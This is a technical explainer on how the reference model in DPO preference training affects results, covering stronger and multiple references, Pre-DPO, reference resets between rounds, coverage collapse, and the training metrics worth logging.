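In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested two stronger references on the SFT models they had used to study β, Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B. One was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, whose own length-controlled win rate was 20.55%. The other was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 34.40%. All these models are now old, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest. The win rates after training on UltraFeedback were:

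| Policy and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 | Best with own SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Mistral reference | 18.74% | 20.25% | 19.58% | 17.18% | 15.34% | 16.25% |
| Mistral-7B, Llama reference | 13.29% | 9.59% | 10.99% | 15.37% | 11.70% | 16.25% |
| Tulu-2-7B, Mistral reference | 7.61% | 7.85% | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate | 10.46% |
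| Tulu-2-7B, Llama reference | 9.79% | 11.17% | 10.31% | 9.16% | 3.29% | 10.46% |

Mistral-7B gained 4 points with the Mistral reference but lost almost a point with the much stronger Llama one. Tulu-2-7B instead rose from 10.46% to 11.17% with the Llama reference and fell to 7.85% with the Mistral one, below the 8.50% it scored before any preference training. The standard error is about one point, so Tulu's gain could be chance, but Mistral's gain and Tulu's drop are more convincing.

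The best result, 20.25%, is slightly below the 20.55% of the reference that produced it, as would be expected if the trained model copied the reference's margins. This limits the result's practical value, because a developer who already has an instruct model of the same size could use that model instead. A larger reference would be more useful if it could pass on some of its ability to a model that is cheaper to run, but the 70-billion-parameter reference raised Tulu's score by only 0.7 points and did not raise Mistral's.

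For Mistral-7B, the choice of reference made more difference at β = 1 than at β = 0.01. At β = 1, its win rate was 20.25% with one reference and 9.59% with another. At β = 0.01, its win rates with the three references, including its own SFT model, were between 15.37% and 17.18%. Tulu fits this pattern less well, because with the Mistral reference it degenerated at small values of β.

### What "compatible" could mean

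Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, and that compatibility probably comes from a shared architecture or shared pretraining data. Mistral-7B fits this explanation because it and its successful reference come from the same base model. Tulu-2-7B fits less well because it comes from Llama 2, while its Llama 3 reference belongs to a later generation with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. DPO can still use such a reference because it needs only the total log-probability of each response, however the model splits it up.

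A compatible reference may instead be one whose margins are about the same size as the policy's. DPO uses only these margins from the reference, so a shared base model can matter only through them. Two models from different families can assign log-probabilities to the same text that differ by hundreds. If their margins on a pair differ by 50, the pair starts with a weight of 0.993 or 0.007 at β = 0.1, depending on which margin is larger. DPO then ignores many pairs for reasons that may have little to do with quality.

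An experiment by Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, supports this second reading. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with two references, itself and either a fine-tuned Llama or an unrelated Mistral model, on a small dataset where ordinary DPO ranked 54% of held-out pairs correctly. With no limit on how far the second reference could differ from the first, accuracy was 51% with the fine-tuned Llama and 45% with Mistral. When they clipped the second reference's log-probabilities to stay near the first's, accuracy rose to 56% with the fine-tuned Llama and 61% with Mistral.

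So a shared base model may matter mostly because it keeps the offsets in a reasonable range. Rescaling or clipping the Mistral reference's margins and training Tulu-2-7B again would test this directly. Liu and colleagues suggest using KL divergence to measure how similar two models are, but warn that the estimates would be noisy. Comparing margins on the training pairs is easier, since DPO computes them anyway.

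### Pre-DPO

In Pre-DPO, Pan and colleagues make the reference from the policy itself, which avoids the search for a compatible outside model. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and freeze the result. They then start again from the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same pairs, using the frozen model as the reference. They call the frozen model a guiding reference because it has already learned from the pairs.

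Suppose the first run raised one pair's margin by 30 and lowered another's by 10. With β = 0.05, the second run starts with weights of 0.82 and 0.38 on these pairs, so it concentrates on pairs whose margins the first run raised. The first pair also keeps a larger weight for longer than in ordinary DPO. Once the policy's margin on it has risen by 30, its weight is still 0.5 in Pre-DPO, while in ordinary DPO it would have fallen to 0.18.

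Pre-DPO resembles the filter of Gao and colleagues, but it reduces the weight of difficult pairs instead of removing them. Unlike their scoring models, its reference has trained on every pair it weights, so if the first run memorised a wrong label, the second run gives that label more weight.

The length-controlled win rates were:

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, DPO reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO, SimPO reference |
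|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (SFT) | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

The second run improved the win rate in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. The gain was 2.2 points when the reference came from DPO and 2.9 when it came from SimPO. Arena-Hard win rates rose by 2.6 points on average, with one small drop, and answers hardly got longer. Most of the individual gains are small compared with the sampling error, but their consistency suggests that the improvement is real.

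Pre-DPO takes two training runs, so Pan and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO trained for two epochs. On the Llama SFT model, the second epoch of DPO raised the win rate from 10.5% to 11.0%, while Pre-DPO reached 12.5%. On the instruct model, the second epoch lowered the win rate from 36.3% to 35.2%, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3%. Extra training steps alone therefore don't explain the gain. The comparison matches the amount of training in the final runs, but Pre-DPO still gets more tuning because β and the learning rate are searched separately in each of its two stages.

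They also tested whether the reference needs to have seen the same pairs. They split UltraFeedback into halves A and B and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Policy's training data | SFT reference | Reference trained on same half | Reference trained on other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Half B | 13.9% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

Pan and colleagues conclude that a reference model works better on data it has already seen. Their evidence is weak, because the advantage is 1.0 point on one half and 0.3 on the other, each within sampling error. On half B, Pre-DPO itself made almost no difference.

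The Pre-DPO paper also reports, as evidence of better data use, that pairs have a higher average weight at the end of Pre-DPO than at the end of DPO. But a pair's weight rises when the reference's margin is larger relative to the policy's, and the first run has already widened the reference's margins. The weights would therefore be higher even if both methods produced the same policy.

### Two runs as one run with a weaker constraint

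Changing the reference also changes how far the policy may move from the SFT model. The formula for the best policy shows by how much. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Gou and Nguyen make this calculation, but it takes only two steps. Start from the SFT model, $\pi_0$, and train with constraint strength $\beta_1$. The best policy is

$$\pi_1(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta_1}$$

Now use $\pi_1$ as the reference for a second run with constraint strength $\beta_2$ and the same reward:

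$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta_2}\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)\left(1/\beta_1+1/\beta_2\right)}$$

This is the best policy for a single run from the SFT model with constraint strength β, where

$$\frac{1}{\beta}=\frac{1}{\beta_1}+\frac{1}{\beta_2}$$

The combined β is always smaller than either of the two. For example, if two responses differ in reward by 1, a run with β = 0.05 is meant to widen the margin between them by 20. A second run with the same β is meant to add another 20, for a total of 40, the same as a single run with β = 0.025.

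The result depends on three assumptions: each run reaches its best policy, both runs use the same data, and the reward has the same scale in both. Real training meets the first only roughly, especially with a small β, when one epoch may end long before the policy reaches the target. The calculation also does not apply to Pre-DPO with a SimPO reference, because SimPO has no $\beta_1$ that measures distance from the SFT model.

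For the four runs with a DPO reference, the best settings that Pan and colleagues found imply these combined strengths:

| Starting model | First β | Second β | Combined β | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (SFT) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 2.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 3.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B (SFT) | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0049 | 2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 1.1 points |

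The search for ordinary DPO covered β values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. It didn't include 0.025, the combined strength for the Llama instruct model, and both SFT models have a combined strength just below 0.005. Some of the gain credited to the guiding reference could therefore have come from reaching a β that the search didn't include.

That can't be the whole explanation. The Llama instruct model had by far the largest change in β, a factor of two, and the largest gain. But for the Qwen SFT model, the combined strength is only 2% below the value used in ordinary DPO, and the win rate still rose by 2.6 points. Either that gain was partly luck or, as Pan and colleagues believe, the unequal weights helped.

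The calculation does explain why the second run needs a larger β. If the first run already used the best value, any further movement overshoots, so the search should favour a strong constraint the second time. In all four cases, the second β was at least as large as the first.

The closest thing to a test of the formula is in an appendix by Liu and colleagues. They took the Mistral-7B model trained with DPO at β = 0.01, which scored 16.24% in this test, used it as the reference and trained the SFT model again:

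| Second β | Combined β | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0100 | 15.20% |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 16.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 14.99% |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 15.07% |
| 0.005 | 0.0033 | 14.80% |

In the first three rows, the combined β is close to 0.01, so the formula predicts about the same result as the first run. The win rates are within 1.3 points of that run's, which is roughly within the range of chance variation. The best of them beat the reference by only half a point, so this experiment gives little support to Pre-DPO's advantage. In the fourth row, the combined β is 0.005, and the formula is less accurate. A single run at that value scored 12.36%, nearly 3 points lower than the two runs in sequence. Two moderate steps may therefore be safer than one long one, even when they have the same target in theory.

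Pre-DPO lacks a control that runs ordinary DPO at the combined strength. For the Llama instruct model, this control would train with the SFT reference at β = 0.025 for one epoch and for two, with the learning rate tuned as carefully as in Pre-DPO. If it matched 39.3%, the guiding reference would be a compute-intensive way to search for β. If it stayed near 36%, the case for better weighting would be much stronger.

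### The constraint in Mixed Preference Optimisation

The same calculation applies to MPO, where PPO replaces the second DPO run. On HH-RLHF, *Mixed Preference Optimization* used β = 0.1 for DPO and an initial KL coefficient of 0.4 for PPO. With the DPO model as PPO's reference, the combined strength is 0.08. With the SFT model as the reference, it is 0.4, because the PPO objective then doesn't depend on the DPO stage, even though training starts from the DPO model. The constraint on the target policy was therefore five times weaker in the version that scored 2.80 than in the version that scored 1.915. For two responses that differ in reward by 1, the target margin moves by 12.5 with the DPO reference and 2.5 with the SFT reference.

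The assumptions fit MPO less well than they fit Pre-DPO. The two stages used different data, with DPO training on the easy pairs and PPO on the hard prompts. The reward scale also differs, because the DPO labels always favour the response with the higher reward score, so a pair with a gap of 2 counts as a certain preference rather than an 88% one. DPO can then learn a larger gap than the reward model gives, which would weaken the combined constraint further, although stopping early has the opposite effect. The coefficient of 0.4 is only a starting value and may have changed during training. The figure of 0.08 is therefore a rough estimate, but the constraint would have been weaker with the DPO reference under any plausible correction.

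The calculation shows how different the two constraints may have been, but not how much of the higher score the difference explains. To find out, Gou and Nguyen would need another run that starts PPO from the DPO model, keeps the SFT model as the reference and lowers the KL coefficient to 0.08. A score near 2.80 would mean that the weaker constraint was enough to produce the higher score.

### Combining several references

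If different models have different strengths, a developer might want to keep the policy close to all of them. The natural objective replaces the single KL penalty with a weighted sum of penalties, one for each reference $\pi_k$, with weights $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Le and colleagues thought an exact solution too difficult and optimised a lower bound on this objective instead. Their method, multi-reference preference optimisation (MRPO), is DPO with a combined reference:

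$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)=\Big(\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

This is a harmonic mean, and the smallest probability dominates it. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, later found the exact solution, which uses a geometric mean:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}$$

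In DPO, the combined reference margin is the weighted average of the individual margins, $\sum_k\alpha_k m_k$, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is an average of logarithms and the normalising constant cancels within each pair. Using seven references in this way therefore means averaging seven lists of offsets and then running ordinary DPO.

Suppose one reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, a margin of 10, and a second reference with equal weight gives −60 and −45, a margin of −15. The geometric mean has a margin of −2.5, halfway between them. The harmonic mean has a margin of about −10, because its value for the chosen response comes almost entirely from the second model and its value for the rejected response from the first. MRPO's combined reference can therefore compare one model's probability for the chosen response with another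 model's probability for the rejected one.

The clipping described earlier limits how far the other references in such a mixture can differ from the starting model. With a limit of 5%, if the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −40, clipping keeps every other reference's log-probability between −42 and −38. Le and colleagues make the limit depend on the probability that the references assign to the response. They also set the weights $\alpha_k$ separately for each pair, giving more weight to a model with a larger margin in either direction.

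They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on UltraFeedback, using each in turn as the starting model and the other two as extra references. Average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics were 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than with ordinary DPO. Mistral improved by 6.8 points on GSM8K, but its average score on the other five benchmarks barely changed. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, gained only 0.2 points from having Mistral as a second reference.

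Le and colleagues also report gains of up to 7 points in the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly. These figures are harder to interpret because they come from the implicit reward, which subtracts the reference margin. DPO and MRPO have different references, so their accuracies measure different things. In all their comparisons, ordinary DPO had only the starting model as its reference, so when Llama benefited from adding Mistral, DPO with Mistral alone as the reference might have done just as well.

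### Whether several references beat the best one

Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) made that comparison in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with each of seven references, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and with all seven together. To combine the seven, they tried both MRPO's combined reference and a weighted sum of separate DPO losses. They also compared the original weighting scheme with four new ones. Two fixed the weights before training, based on either each reference's accuracy or the size of its margins on validation data. The other two adjusted the weights during training. One used the margins in the previous batch, and the other used trial and error to favour references that had recently improved accuracy.

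On SafeRLHF, single-reference DPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly than every multi-reference method for six of the seven references. The exception was Phi-3-Medium, the largest model, whose margins were large but often wrong. Weighting by margin size gave this model most of the influence, which helps to explain why the margin-weighted methods did badly. On UltraFeedback, one multi-reference method, the sum of DPO losses weighted by validation accuracy, had a higher average accuracy than the single references, but its lead was within the error bars. There is therefore no convincing evidence that any weighting beats the best single reference.

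The study is a weaker test of MRPO than it appears, because the MRPO loss that Wu and Echarghaoui print does not clip the references. Le and colleagues had already found that training with unrelated models is unstable without clipping. The original method did break down on UltraFeedback, producing invalid gradients within the first five batches.

In the DPO gradient, the reference model affects only the weight on each preference pair. This weight is always positive, so changing the reference can change the size of a pair's update but not its direction. Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the references pull the policy in conflicting directions, but this cannot happen on any single pair.

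They also conclude that the choice of reference hardly matters, and that the reference mainly serves to keep the text grammatical. Their choice of β may explain much of this. They used β = 0.1 with the average log-probability per token, which for a 200-token response is like using β = 0.0005 in ordinary DPO. At this setting, even a large change of 1 in a reference's per-token margin moves a pair's starting weight only from 0.5 to 0.525, so no reference could have changed the weights much. At the larger values of β that Liu and colleagues tried, the choice of reference changed the result by ten points.

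The experiment was limited in other ways. Each run used 5,000 pairs for one epoch, with three or five random samples of the data and no full search for β or the learning rate. The only measure was ranking accuracy, which can rise while a model's answers get worse, and nobody judged the text the models wrote.

A developer with several candidate references can score the pairs once with each, save the offsets and compare single-reference runs before combining references. Each candidate needs its own search for β, and a stronger reference may need a value of 1 or more. The SFT model should get an equally thorough search, including values between the usual steps. Otherwise, a new reference may look better only because it allows the policy to move further.

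## Replacing the reference between rounds of training

A fixed reference has less and less influence on DPO as training goes on. Once the policy's margin on a pair is far above the reference's, the pair's weight is close to zero, and training stalls as the weights shrink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the stale reference problem and attributes it to a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss, but DPO has no separate penalty. The usual remedy is to replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which returns every pair to a weight of 0.5. Developers can do this during a run, between parts of a dataset, after collecting new pairs, or when they move from DPO to reinforcement learning.

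### Trust-region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference while a run is in progress. Their soft update blends the policy's parameters θ into the reference's after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Their hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and leaves the reference alone in between.

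On small Pythia models, the soft update worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. Values this large keep the reference very close to the policy. At α = 0.6, if the policy moves by the same amount at each step, the reference trails it by only two thirds of a step. Every pair's weight then stays near 0.5 for the whole run, and only the learning rate and the number of steps, not β, limit how far the policy can go. The hard update worked best with τ = 512, which amounts to ordinary DPO for 512 steps at a time.

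These settings don't automatically transfer to other training setups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that applies the blend only at intervals, so the reference changes much more slowly for the same α. At a batch size of 128, one pass over UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs takes 469 steps, so a hard update with τ = 512 would never happen. And because the reference changes during training, its log-probabilities can't be computed just once beforehand.

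Gorbatovski and colleagues expected resets to reduce over-optimisation, where further training makes the answers worse. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and the lost probability goes to text outside the data. They suspect that training can't easily reverse this once the weights are small and the loss is nearly flat. In a toy problem averaged over 100 runs, DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, while both versions of trust-region DPO moved it to the chosen responses. A reset restores the size of the updates but not their direction, so the algebra doesn't guarantee the same result in a language model.

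For Pythia models of three sizes, GPT-4 compared trust-region DPO with DPO on 500 prompts each from HH-RLHF and TL;DR. The hard version won more often than it lost in five of six comparisons, and the soft version in three of six. A lead needs to be about eight points to exceed chance variation, and only two of the twelve were. The results on Llama-3-8B, with α = 0.8 and τ = 32, look much better:

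| Training | SFT model, length-controlled | SFT model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, length-controlled | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.5% | 3.2% | 24.9% | 19.1% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| Soft update | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| Hard update | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

However, the DPO row comes from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper. Their SFT model scored 6.2% before preference training, not 8.5%, so the rows may not share a starting model. Yuan and colleagues later got 24.3% from DPO on a Llama-3-8B SFT model. Using that result as the baseline would cut the gain from more than 9 points to about 3. On the instruct model, the raw win rate rose by about 9 points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only about 3, which suggests that the answers got longer.

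A better argument for trust-region DPO comes from an experiment in which Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with both ordinary and trust-region DPO, at several values of β. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 score its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The two methods did equally well close to the SFT model. As the divergence grew, ordinary DPO's scores began to fall sooner, and trust-region DPO reached a higher peak. Lowering β in ordinary DPO therefore didn't reproduce the gain, although the experiment covers only a small, old model.

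### Stepwise and iterated DPO

*sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) divides the preference pairs into chunks $D_1,\dots,D_T$ and replaces the reference after each chunk. Let $M_0$ be the SFT model. Round $t$ trains on $D_t$ with $M_{t-1}$ as both the starting policy and the reference, producing $M_t$. Each pair is used once, so the total amount of training is the same as in a single DPO run.

The idea came from a test on two 7-billion-parameter models, where a reference of the same size that had already been through DPO gave better results than either the SFT model or a 70-billion-parameter model. Stepwise DPO produces such a reference without outside help. Kim and colleagues put the easiest data first, and define an easy dataset as one where the starting model more often scores the chosen response higher. For SOLAR 10.7B, that meant 12,000 OpenOrca pairs followed by 60,000 from UltraFeedback.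 The average scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 69.51 |
| DPO on all pairs at once | 72.67 |
| Stepwise DPO, random split | 72.56 |
| Stepwise DPO, easy dataset first | 74.31 |

The run on randomly split data also replaced the reference between rounds but did no better than ordinary DPO, so replacing the reference alone didn't produce the gain. The order of the data may have helped, or finishing on UltraFeedback alone may have. A run with the same order and the SFT model as a fixed reference would show whether replacing the reference contributed anything. More than two thirds of the gain over DPO came from TruthfulQA. In tests where the model writes answers, its score rose from 61.0 to 68.8 on EQ-Bench, which covers emotional understanding, but only from 7.35 to 7.43 on MT-Bench, which rates chat quality out of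 ten.

Kim and colleagues argue that each new reference sets a stricter lower bound for the policy, because its margins are larger. The mean reference margin on UltraFeedback rose from −38.6 under the SFT model to −25.1 after the first round. But the policy starts the next round as a copy of that reference, so its margins equal the reference's and every pair again has a weight of 0.5.

After the second round, which trained on UltraFeedback itself, the mean margin on those pairs was 84.4. Kim and colleagues see this as overfitting and warn against downloading a reference that may already have been trained on the pairs. Pre-DPO deliberately uses a reference trained on the same pairs. If the policy starts from the SFT model instead of a copy of the reference, a pair with these average margins has a starting weight of 0.998 at β = 0.05.

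Iterated DPO also collects new data in each round. The current policy generates responses, a judge labels them, and the policy becomes the reference for training on the new pairs. Because the data and the reference change together, we can't tell which change led to a gain like the one Xu and colleagues got from repeated resampling.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to replace the reference when a policy learns from its own samples. They measure coverage by how many samples a policy needs, on average, to produce one of the best possible responses:

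$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. A policy that writes a best response one time in six has $C_\pi=6$. A lower $C_\pi$ is better.

In coverage collapse, the average reward rises while the best responses become rarer. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 15%, 70% and 15% to three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, so the average reward is 0.78. The model computes these probabilities from an adjustable score for each response. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm behind PPO, changes each score by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The best response's score rises by 0.15 × 0.22 = 0.033, but the second-best response's score rises by 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.084, because the model already produces it more often. After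 one step of size 1, the average reward has risen to 0.80, but the probability of the best response has fallen from 15.0% to 14.8%.

Huang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme. For any ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem where the starting model has $C_\pi\le 6$, but REINFORCE makes $C_\pi$ exponentially large in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ before the average reward stays within ε of the maximum. By then the policy almost never samples a best response, so it has almost nothing to learn from, and training takes exponentially many steps. This happens even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength. A strong penalty would keep the best responses available but also stop the policy from getting within ε of the maximum. On the same problem, drawing a few samples from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest reward could find a best response.

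### How a reset changes the target

With a fixed reference, the target of training is $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalising constant, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. After a reset, the target for the next round becomes

$$\pi^*_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If every round reaches its target exactly, the policy after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta}$. By the combined-constraint formula, that is also the target of a single run with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$. But each round moves the policy only a short distance, under a penalty strong enough to preserve coverage, and makes the best responses more probable.

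The main theorem allows for rounds that only come close to their targets. It requires the KL divergence between the policy and its target at the end of every round to be at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_0\,T^2\ln(eT)}$$

where $C_0$ is the starting model's coverage. The final policy's average reward is then within $\beta\ln(2C_0)/T$ of the maximum. For a share of at least $1-1/(2\sqrt{\ln(eT)})$ of prompts, every policy along the way also writes a best response at least half as often as the starting model.

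With $C_0=6$, β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, getting within 0.01 of the maximum takes 249 rounds, each of which must end within a KL divergence of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of its target. The coverage guarantee then holds for about 80% of prompts. Real training is far less precise. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps on each batch.

The theorem applies to any policies that give every response some probability. To show that a practical algorithm can meet the tolerance, Huang and colleagues make stronger assumptions, namely that the model only reweights a fixed set of features and that the reward is linear in those features. Then a simplified PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε³, not exponentially. The experiment in the main text is a simulation on a modified version of the constructed problem. In it, training with a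 reset every 100 steps converged much sooner than REINFORCE, which spent a long time on a plateau.

The theory supports resetting the reference in reinforcement learning and iterated DPO more than in DPO on a fixed dataset. Collapse stalls training because the policy stops sampling the responses it needs to learn from. In a fixed dataset, a pair contributes to the gradient even if the policy would rarely generate the chosen response, so trust-region and stepwise DPO need a different justification.

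In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed reference, the SFT model, with a moving one, the policy that had generated the current batch, in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was higher with the moving reference, at 16.7% against 15.2% for Qwen3-0.6B and 4.8% against 3.8% for Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute the gain to less noise, since the moving reference matches the policy that wrote the samples. But the reference here is the baseline against which a reward model scores individual tokens, not part of a KL penalty, so changing it alters the reward signal rather than the limit on drift. The result fits the case for moving references but doesn't test the theorem.

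### Reinforcement learning after DPO

Like MPO, several open recipes run DPO and then reinforcement learning, though they treat the reference differently. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Tülu 3 models, describes reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The developers kept the KL penalty and measured it from the model at the start of reinforcement learning. When that model is the DPO model, this is the arrangement that Gou and Nguyen recommend.

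The Tülu developers also tried starting from the SFT model on GSM8K. Both starting models reached the same reward on the training problems, but at the same β the SFT model had to move further from its reference. The stronger starting model usually did better on test problems. Moving further from the reference didn't reliably raise the reward on GSM8K or MATH. Adding a reward model's scores to the checked rewards made results worse, which matters for MPO because its PPO stage relies on a reward model alone.

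*Olmo 3* keeps the order but drops the KL term. Its developers wanted to allow larger updates and found that removing the term neither destabilised training nor caused over-optimisation. Clipping still limits how much the policy gains from moving away from the one that generated the batch, but the loss no longer measures distance from the DPO model. They compared the two starting points on a 7-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning:

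| Training | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The model trained with DPO was 2.6 points ahead before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points ahead afterwards, so it kept most of its lead. These are single runs, and the training data differed somewhat because the developers filtered the problems separately for each starting model. But the reinforcement learning had no KL term, so a better reference can't explain the gain, and the DPO model must have helped as a starting point.

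DPO and reinforcement learning improved different skills. In three-run averages for the released 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 43.9% to 50.6%, and reinforcement learning added only 1.5 points. DPO lowered the IFEval score from 77.9 to 75.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88.2.

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, follows the same order. It trains Olmo's SFT model with DPO, and Olmo's DPO model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. It doesn't compare starting points, so it shows only that the recipe is still in use in late 2026. Other developers keep the KL term and reset its reference periodically. Huang and colleagues cite the training of DeepSeek's models and ProRL, a project on long reinforcement learning runs, as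 examples. ProRL's developers reset the reference because the penalty against a fixed one could dominate the loss and slow training.

### The cost of resets and when to stop

Each reset cancels the penalty for the distance already covered, so a policy can be close to its latest reference and far from the SFT model. The total distance also grows faster than the number of rounds. If every round reaches its target and the SFT model's rewards are normally distributed, the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model after $T$ rounds is

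$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}\big)=\frac{T^2}{2\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

If each of five rounds moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.1 from its current reference, the total divergence is 2.5, not 0.5. Errors in the reward accumulate in the same way. If a reward model overrates long answers, every round favours length again, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back to where it began.

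The developer therefore needs a stopping rule outside the loss, and should keep the SFT model after replacing it as the reference. After each round, the developer can sample the policy's answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts and average $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$ over them to estimate the total KL divergence from the SFT model. A judge not used for labelling or rewards should rate the same answers.

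A workable rule is to compare each new checkpoint with the best one so far on 500 prompts, and to return to the best one after two rounds without an improvement. If there are no ties, a checkpoint has to win about 54.5% of the comparisons for its lead to exceed chance variation. If the rounds are too short, they will rarely produce a lead that large, and the rule will stop training too early.

It also helps to set a KL level in advance at which to check the model more closely. A few ordinary DPO runs at different values of β will show roughly where quality starts to fall. Reaching that point is a reason to read the answers and test skills that the training data don't cover, but not necessarily to stop, because trust-region DPO stayed good beyond it in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiment.

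When a program checks the answers, the developer can watch for coverage collapse directly by tracking the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in, say, 16 attempts. If average accuracy rises while this share falls, the policy is losing solutions it used to find, and returning to an earlier checkpoint with a stronger penalty is safer. A large distance from the starting model isn't harmful in itself. *Olmo 3* extended reinforcement learning on its 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps without a KL term, and performance was still improving when the compute ran out. Most of the rewards in that run came from checkable tasks. A learned reward model is easier to exploit, so drift needs closer monitoring when one supplies the rewards.

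## Checking a run for signs of bad data or a bad reference

A DPO run can go wrong while its loss falls smoothly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes at seven values of β. They found hardly any relationship between DPO's loss and how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries. The share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted GPT-4's preferences no better. Under a loose constraint (a low β), the models did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse, so a developer who watches only the loss will notice the decline too late.

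### Quantities to log

| Quantity | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, separately | Whether the margin grows because the chosen response gains or because the rejected one loses |
| Policy margin and reference margin, per pair | Which pairs the policy ranks wrongly, and which are pessimistic |
| Distribution of pair weights | Which pairs still drive training, and where the policy is moving against the label |
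| Length of generated answers | Drift towards long answers, or a lost end-of-sequence token |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | How far the policy has moved on its own text |

The standard metrics in *DPO Trainer*, a manual page for Hugging Face's popular training library, include the policy's log-probabilities and the implicit rewards. They omit the pair weights, answer length, KL divergence and the reference's log-probabilities, the last of which twinkle-kit's *DPOMetric* includes. A developer can still recover the average reference margin by dividing the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected answers by β and subtracting the result from the policy margin. With a policy margin of 10, a reward difference of 0.3 and β = 0.1, the reference margin is 7.

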